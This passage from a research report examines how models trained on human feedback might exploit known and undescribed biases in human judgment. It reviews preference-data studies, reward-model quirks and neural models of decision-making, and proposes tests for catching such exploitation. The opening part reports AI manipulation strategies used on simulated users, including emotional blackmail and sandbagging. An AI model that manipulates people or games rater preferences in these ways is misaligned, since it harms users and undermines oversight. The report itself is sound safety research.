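Whether a reply is manipulative is a matter of judgment, with no objective answer to check against. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. But the main results come from GPT-4o's scores, and GPT-4o also rated how well the simulated user resisted. Its manipulation totals and resistance ratings had a correlation of −0.89, though some of that may be because the same model produced both.

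The results for individual strategies suggest that common ones aren't always effective. Strategic sandbagging, in which a model feigns weakness or holds back, was one of the three most frequent strategies, yet simulated users resisted slightly more where it was common. Emotional blackmail was rare but had the strongest association with giving in (a correlation of −0.81). An experiment on real people would do better to start with emotional blackmail than with the most common strategies.

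### Letting the data suggest the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, search preference data without naming any bias in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
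2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its activity better than chance.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the probability that a response wins, with the difference in length held constant.

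The regression for feature $j$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + g\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activity for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function that also appears in the Bradley–Terry formula. A large $b_j$ means that the feature strongly predicts which response people chose.

The first two steps don't use people's choices, so a company can run them before it pays any raters. If both responses in every pair are equally blunt, for example, collecting more choices won't show whether people value tact.

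Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, PRISM (in which people discussed contentious topics), a collection of Reddit posts, and the mixture used for Tülu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On average, they captured 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over chance and 84 percent of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. In Community Alignment, 60.4 percent of raters' written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features chosen at random.

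| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in the probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasizes sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 points |
| Refuses the request | Chatbot Arena | −31 points |
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | Chatbot Arena | +19 points |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 points |

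The most troubling finding is that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. A reward model trained on the Arena votes picked the safe response in only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. After Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 labels with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss of other abilities.

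A similar search can start from the reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 online post, searched a model trained on HH-RLHF for features that changed the score when removed, then checked them with newly written responses. Adding "You're right. I'm wrong." to a correct answer raised its score, even though nobody had corrected the chatbot. Web links lowered the score so much that an irrelevant fact about Paris scored higher than a made-up link.

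One commenter on the post asked whether this was any better than reading high-scoring responses and testing one's guesses, which is how laboratories had already found the preference for length. Another counted links in the training data and found 940 comparisons in which only the rejected response contained one, and 199 in which only the preferred response did. The count explained much of the model's bias against links, but it required someone to suspect links first.

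### Patterns written as code

Descriptions in words can be vague, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might check whether a response has more than a certain number of list items. The model writes the patterns without access to the labels, and the method then keeps those that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

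Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench 2, a six-part benchmark for reward models. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure, mainly length and formatting, and were associated with rejected responses. In the part on factual accuracy, Markdown headers predicted the label. In the safety part, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, and the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with it as without it.

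These patterns resemble known biases of reward models, and the search found them without any prior description of them. But it examined only the benchmark's data, so it doesn't show that any reward model relies on them. The same study found that models don't always rely on the patterns in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They rewrote the text to remove each of ten patterns while preserving its meaning. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one pattern with an odds ratio of about 10, even though that is a strong correlation.

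Another test used movie reviews, and the patterns were words that express sentiment. These words predicted the label well, but rewriting reviews without them while keeping the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions in any of the 13 cases tested. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. A search for correlations would have listed them alongside real shortcuts.

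In Precise_IF, the part of RewardBench 2 about following exact instructions, none of the 95 candidates was significant. The correct responses there may have no common surface pattern, or they may have one that a line of code can't easily express, such as a difference in tone. The search can't distinguish these possibilities, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the data are free of bias.

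### What a hit shows

A feature that predicts approval may reflect a bias, but it may equally reflect a legitimate taste or indicate quality. The votes against refusals, though alarming, may not involve a cognitive bias. Someone who asks for toxic content, gets it and votes for it may well vote the same way after an hour's thought. A developer has good reason to reject that preference because of the harm to others, but a chatbot that learned to satisfy it wouldn't be exploiting a flaw in the voter's judgment.

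The penalty for sustainability is probably not a political preference, since 75 percent of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters were probably right to prefer an answer that kept to the question. A reward model could still generalize wrongly from these sound judgments and penalize every mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

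Formatting seems to be partly a matter of taste. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. No other preference varied as much from person to person. Variation alone doesn't rule out a bias, since people also differ in how easily neat formatting impresses them.

Any of these explanations could account for the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF. A direct answer is better when the chatbot can answer reliably, and some people dislike hedging. But raters may also mistake confidence for accuracy. Comparing hurried and unhurried raters, as described earlier for length, could test this too if they rated confident and hedged versions of both right and wrong answers.

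If the hurried raters preferred the confident wrong answers and the unhurried raters did not, an experimenter could train a reward model on each group's choices and have both models score the same versions of the answers. If only the model trained on the hurried choices scored the confident wrong answers higher, it would have learned that preference from the raters' mistakes. If a chatbot became more confident when wrong after training with that reward model, but not after training with the other, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

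The experiment depends on knowing what to edit. The features that Movva and colleagues found leave about a third of the reward model's predictive power unexplained, and their method drops any feature whose description fails the check on new pairs. A consistent pattern in people's judgments could therefore influence a reward model but be missing from the list of hits because nobody had described it successfully.

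## Cognitive processes that no theory describes

There is no reason to think that psychologists' catalogue of cognitive biases is complete. An undescribed process is a regularity in human judgment that no existing psychological theory states. The worry that a model could exploit one without anybody noticing rests on three premises:

1. Training fits a model to what people do, not to what psychologists have written about them.
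2. What people do contains regularities that no theory states.
3. Checks for exploitation look for things that somebody can already name.

If all three are true, some exploitation could pass every check, but it does not follow that any does. A regularity missing from the theories may help people instead of misleading them, or it may affect every output equally, in which case exploiting it would give a model no advantage.

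### Models learn from behavior

Models can learn from human behavior without using any psychological theory. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their learner model to recorded choices, with no term in its loss for any such theory. The same is true of reward models and feed-ranking models.

Psychological theory can still influence a learned model indirectly. Bourgin (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, argues that ordinary machine learning needs massive samples to predict people because human choices are so noisy. Bourgin therefore trained a network on choices simulated by a psychological theory before training it on real ones. Similarly, a chatbot is trained on a great deal of writing about psychology before anyone rates its answers. It may therefore exploit known biases first, but later training will reward anything else that raises the score. Companies also usually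 have far more data than psychologists, so their models can pick up regularities too weak for a laboratory study to find.

### Networks that predict choices better than theories

If a network trained only on choices predicts new choices better than every theory, the theories must be leaving something out. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with choices between two gambles, each a set of possible payoffs and their probabilities. Its dataset covers 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier one.

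Classic theories give each gamble a value of the form

$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a payoff and $p_i$ its probability. The function $u$ converts money into subjective value, and $\pi$ converts a probability into the weight people give it. Expected utility theory leaves probabilities as they are, while prospect theory lets people distort them. Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn the best possible curves for each theory. They also trained an unconstrained network, which could combine the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way.

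| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory on these data. The unconstrained network did better mainly because the value it gave one gamble could depend on the contents of the other, which the classic formula rules out.

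The last row of the table is a theory the researchers wrote after looking at where the network and the older theories disagreed. It blends two value curves and two probability curves in a way that depends on both gambles. If one gamble is plainly better, it predicts a fixed probability instead. It predicted choices on unseen problems about as well as the unconstrained network, and its curves look much like the classic ones. The older theories mostly lacked a rule for when each of them applies.

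The theories had predicted better than the networks on datasets the size of earlier ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple because there was too little data to support more complicated ones. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) also predicted people's strategic choices better than existing theories did, using networks trained on more than 2,400 two-player games. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) reports better predictions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it compares the network with statistical baselines, so the result is weaker evidence that psychological theories are incomplete.

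### Finding what a theory leaves out

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why it helps to compare a theory with a network instead of with the raw data. Suppose people's true tendency in situation $x$ is $f(x)$, a theory predicts $g(x)$, and the recorded choices $y$ add random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The theory's average squared error is then

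$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

The first term on the right is what the theory gets wrong, and the second is noise that no theory could predict. In a dataset with very many situations, the theory's largest errors tend to come from noise. A network trained on enough data averages much of the noise away, so its disagreements with the theory are a better indication of where the theory is wrong. The method is called scientific regret minimization because it counts only the errors a theory could have avoided.

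The researchers applied it to about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should kill. The theory's largest raw error came from a dilemma in which 99.4 percent of 649 people chose to sacrifice four humans to save a dog and three cats. Only 11 to 26 percent made that choice in 44 nearly identical dilemmas. Both the theory and the network predicted figures in that range, so revising the theory to fit the 99.4 percent result would have meant fitting a fluke.

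The theory's disagreements with the network were more useful. When a human was crossing illegally and an animal legally, the theory often predicted that most people would save the animal, while the network correctly predicted that most would save the human. Adding a rule that favors humans over animals fixed this but created errors for criminals, whom people protected less. After four rounds of such changes, the theory predicted 76.8 percent of decisions, the same as the network.

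Agrawal and colleagues then registered new predictions in advance and tested them in new experiments. People choosing between a human and a dog saved the human 11 to 28 percent less often if the human was a criminal. People also seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Three of the four differences predicted for this second effect were statistically significant.

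A network with very few internal units can be easier to interpret. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted such networks to eight datasets of people and animals learning from rewards. The networks often had 1 to 4 units, although those with 5 to 20 usually predicted human choices best. The networks predicted choices better than classical models that tracked the same number of changing quantities, though sometimes only modestly.

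The small networks also revealed patterns that the classical models lacked. In Q-learning, the value of an unrewarded option drifts toward zero, but in a network fitted to a monkey's choices, it drifted toward the value of the other option. Suppose the two options are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and values move a fifth of the way at each step. After one failure, Q-learning would lower the better option to 0.48, below the other, but the monkey's rule would lower it only to 0.58. When the researchers added this rule to a classical model, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. Additions drawn from networks fitted to people also improved the classical models of human learning.

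These discoveries support the premise that behavior contains regularities that theories omit. They also show that researchers can describe such a regularity fairly quickly once they have a good predictor to compare with a theory. These regularities are not necessarily flaws. In some rats and mice, a reward that followed an unusual event made the animal indifferent between its options, a pattern that none of the classical models contained. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.62). A model that relied on such a process in people might benefit them.

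### A discovery that partly reflected its dataset

A network can also predict choices better than the theories by learning something about how researchers collected the data. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on Peterson and colleagues' gambles could predict choices in an earlier laboratory study. The larger training dataset came from online workers, and the laboratory data came from 446 participants at two Israeli universities.

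Networks did better on the kind of data they were trained on. A network trained on the laboratory choices had a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and 17 points on the online ones. For a network trained on the online choices, the error was 11 points on new online problems and 14 points on the laboratory ones.

The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. For nearly all such pairs, laboratory participants chose the better gamble 84 to 100 percent of the time, while online workers chose it 62 to 97 percent of the time. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were just less careful. To test this, they took the network trained on the laboratory data and assumed that 27.6 percent of online workers guessed at random. For everyone else, they multiplied the log-odds of each choice by 0.62, which makes preferences less decisive.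 If 95 percent of laboratory participants would pick a gamble, this correction predicts that 76 percent of online workers would. The two adjustments accounted for more than half of the gap between the networks trained on the two datasets.

So part of the apparent improvement in explaining human decision-making probably came from capturing the behavior of inattentive workers. The rest may be real, since the correction left some of the gap unexplained and Thomas and colleagues did not show that the effects of one gamble on another were noise.

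Noise from inattentive guessing is mostly of no use to a model for exploiting people. It pulls every choice toward an even split but doesn't change which gamble most people prefer, so a model that ranks options by popularity would rank them the same way without it. The noise becomes exploitable if the model can influence how much people guess. For example, a shopping site could learn to make prices hard to compare and so sell more to careless buyers. But existing theories already describe inattention, and a standard test that varied how easy the prices were to compare could detect its effect.

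### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the broadest attempt to predict human behavior with one network. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data better than specialized psychological models did in all but one experiment. On average, the improvement was like raising the probability assigned to a person's actual response from 57 percent to about 64 percent.

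Binz and colleagues used Centaur for scientific regret minimization in a study where people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had suggested that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This explained the choices better than the original study's three strategies, but Centaur still predicted them better. The remaining errors were cases in which people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it, so Binz and colleagues replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this reduced the score from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly below Centaur's 72.5. Without Centaur, the dataset of fewer than 100 participants would have been much too small for this method.

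*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) has AI agents build theories from experiments on participants that Centaur simulates. It tests these theories on ten experiments with real people and concludes that such theories can generalize to humans.

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it resembles a mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that on one well-known task, other language models given only a description of the task's structure fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. They argue that many mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so a good fit doesn't reveal which one people use. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues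 tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) describes similar objections, including that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can.

Even if it doesn't think like a person, a network can show that theories omit something if it predicts people better for reasons that have to do with people. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur's predictions by removing the instructions from four tasks or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models on all four, and on two it did so when given only the list of earlier choices. It did best with the full text, so it does use information about the task, but part of its advantage apparently comes from simple patterns such as repeating or alternating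 answers.

Those patterns in behavior are real, but they may not amount to a new process. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that the comparison put the psychological models at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur can infer from someone's earlier choices that they are unusually cautious, for example. Some of its lead may therefore reflect differences between people that the theories could have described if they had been fitted to each person.

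### Features without words

The claim that checks look only for what somebody can name combines two problems. People may have no name for the feature in the model's output, or no name for the mental process it affects. Only the first problem prevents an editing test, because an investigator must know which feature to edit but can measure its effect without a theory of why it works. For example, the padding test would still have found that people preferred padded answers if they had liked them for a reason no psychologist had thought of.

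Even searches that don't begin with a list of biases depend on descriptions. Movva and colleagues kept only features that a language model could describe, and UNMASK, which needs a line of code for each pattern, found nothing significant in one part of its benchmark. Automatic explanation can also fail when suitable words exist. Thomas and colleagues already knew that the difference between their two networks depended largely on how much better one gamble was than the other. They tested whether a popular attribution method would recover this. The method attributed most of the difference to the individual payoffs and probabilities, and the useful concepts were not straightforward to extract from its results.

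People can sometimes learn a concept from examples before anyone can describe it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, which suggests that they learned something from the examples, although the group was very small and practice alone may have helped.

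Chess has the advantage that a strong program can confirm that an unfamiliar move is good. If people learned to recognize an unfamiliar kind of persuasive answer, they would still have to decide whether they wanted it to influence them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that have no name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they add a new word to a language model and adjust only the numbers that represent it, so that using the word in a prompt produces a certain kind of response. One of their words controls the length of responses, and another makes responses more varied. Both concepts already had ordinary names, so these demonstrations show that a new word can control a model, but they don't show that it can capture something people have no way to say.

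Such words might help detect exploitation. One proposal is to collect answers that hurried raters preferred and unhurried raters rejected, then train a new word on them. A chatbot could then write the same answer with and without the word, which would give investigators edited pairs even if nobody could describe the difference. The word might combine several features, including harmless ones, so investigators would still have to show the pairs to new raters. They could also have people study the pairs, as the grandmasters studied their puzzles, to see whether those who learned to spot the difference stopped being influenced by it.

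### Testing whether an influence fades

The standard of considered judgment concerns how people would respond under better conditions, so it can be tested without naming either the feature or the process. Agan and colleagues varied the time people had, and Wen and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after training. One proposal for a general test is to combine the two methods, which neither study did.

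Raters would compare two answers to each question, one from before the model trained on human responses and one from after. Some would choose quickly, as ordinary users do. Others would have plenty of time, the relevant facts and an explanation of what the training rewarded. Suppose the later answer wins 70 percent of the hurried comparisons and 55 percent of the careful ones. Its advantage, measured in log-odds, is then about three quarters smaller in the careful comparisons. The training has evidently taught the model something that works better on hurried people, though this test doesn't identify what.

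Telling people about an influence that nobody understands could disturb them, but a general warning like the one Orchinik and Rand used may be enough.

As with the test of padded answers, a group given the facts but no extra time would help distinguish a bias from missing information. Even then, an effect can fade for reasons other than exploitation. For example, a joke is less funny after ten minutes of analysis, but that doesn't mean the person who laughed at it was exploited. The experimenter should therefore also ask people whether they still approve of their first response.

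The test would miss several kinds of exploitation:

- **Influences that survive reflection.** The Müller-Lyer illusion and the altered photographs that Veerabadran and colleagues studied still affect people who take their time. An outside standard can reveal such cases, such as the unaltered photograph or a ruler. There is no ruler for whether an essay deserved to be convincing.
- **Slow influences.** An hour in a laboratory can't reproduce a year with a feed. If the feed has gradually changed what someone approves of, their careful answers may already reflect the change.
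- **Influences on a small minority.** Suppose a tactic raises the chance of approval from 50 to 100 percent for one user in 50 and does nothing to anyone else. The average rises by a single percentage point. Detecting that reliably would take about 39,000 people in each group if each made one choice. Testing the same people many times, or looking separately at different kinds of users, would help.

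An influence can pass the test and still be illegitimate, because an experiment can only approximate the conditions for considered judgment. For example, the explanation may have left out something that would have changed people's minds.

### Testing a policy on a theory-based simulator

Another test is whether a known process is enough to explain a model's success. An investigator would run the model's policy, its learned rule for what to show people and when, on both people and a simulator built from the best available psychological theory. If the policy influenced people but not the simulator, its success might depend on something the theory leaves out.

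Dezfouli and colleagues did something close to this. They ran the adversary trained for people against a network fitted to Q-learning, and it lost most of its effect. Using this comparison to detect exploitation is this report's suggestion, not theirs. Q-learning would also be too weak a baseline. CATIE, whose schedule won the static part of the choice engineering contest, would be a fairer one for that task.

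The main danger is that the simulator is simply a poor model of people. Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict people well and still behave nothing like them. For example, a task might have two options, one of which pays off more often until they switch halfway through. A model that just predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right most of the time, because people usually repeat themselves. But if the model plays alone, it keeps choosing the same option long after the switch.

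Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When it generated its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never adapted. In another task, people explored more when they had more choices left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, but a simulator can match people on one measure and not on another. Their study compared total rewards and an estimated exploration bonus, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed over the course of each game.

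A policy might fail on such a simulator because the simulator is too hard to influence, rather than because people have an undescribed process. Before drawing conclusions, an investigator could check that the simulator reproduces people's behavior under ordinary conditions when it makes its own choices, that it responds to a policy known to work through a described bias, such as anchoring, and that it has about as much noise as the people in the test. The noise should match because Thomas and colleagues showed how easily a difference in carelessness can be mistaken for a difference in thinking.

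Adding a network fitted to human choices, like the learner model in the steering experiments, would make the result easier to interpret:

| Works on people | Works on the fitted network | Works on the theory's simulator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A described process may be enough |
| Yes | Yes | No | The theory omits a regularity, or its simulator is poor |
| Yes | No | No | Both miss something, perhaps because the policy creates unfamiliar situations |
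| No | Yes | No | The policy relies on a quirk of the network |

The first row doesn't rule out an undescribed process. A policy might exploit one in people while succeeding on the simulator in another way, or it might combine a known bias with an unknown one. Comparing the sizes of the effects could hint at either case. If the simulator had passed the earlier checks and the policy shifted 20 percent of people's choices but only 8 percent of the simulator's, the theory would leave more than half of the effect on people unexplained.

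The second row doesn't establish exploitation either. The policy may have found a way to help people that no theory describes, like the one that helped the mice, and only a test of considered judgment can distinguish help from exploitation. That test can also detect exploitation when the simulator comparison shows nothing unusual, because existing theories can describe a harmful influence. The simulator is useful for showing whether a search through known biases could have found the cause.

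Suitable simulators exist mainly for simple laboratory tasks. Even there, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, theory-driven models can't reveal mechanisms outside their built-in assumptions. No theory yet predicts which of two essays a person will find convincing, so we would learn very little from a chatbot's failure to persuade a theory-based simulated reader. On a bandit task, however, researchers could already compare a policy's effects on people and on a simulator. They could examine the trials where the policy moved people but not the simulator, as Agrawal and colleagues examined the errors of their moral theory, then add a candidate process to the simulator and run the policy again. If the simulator then responded as people do, researchers would have a description of the process and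 could look for it with ordinary checks.
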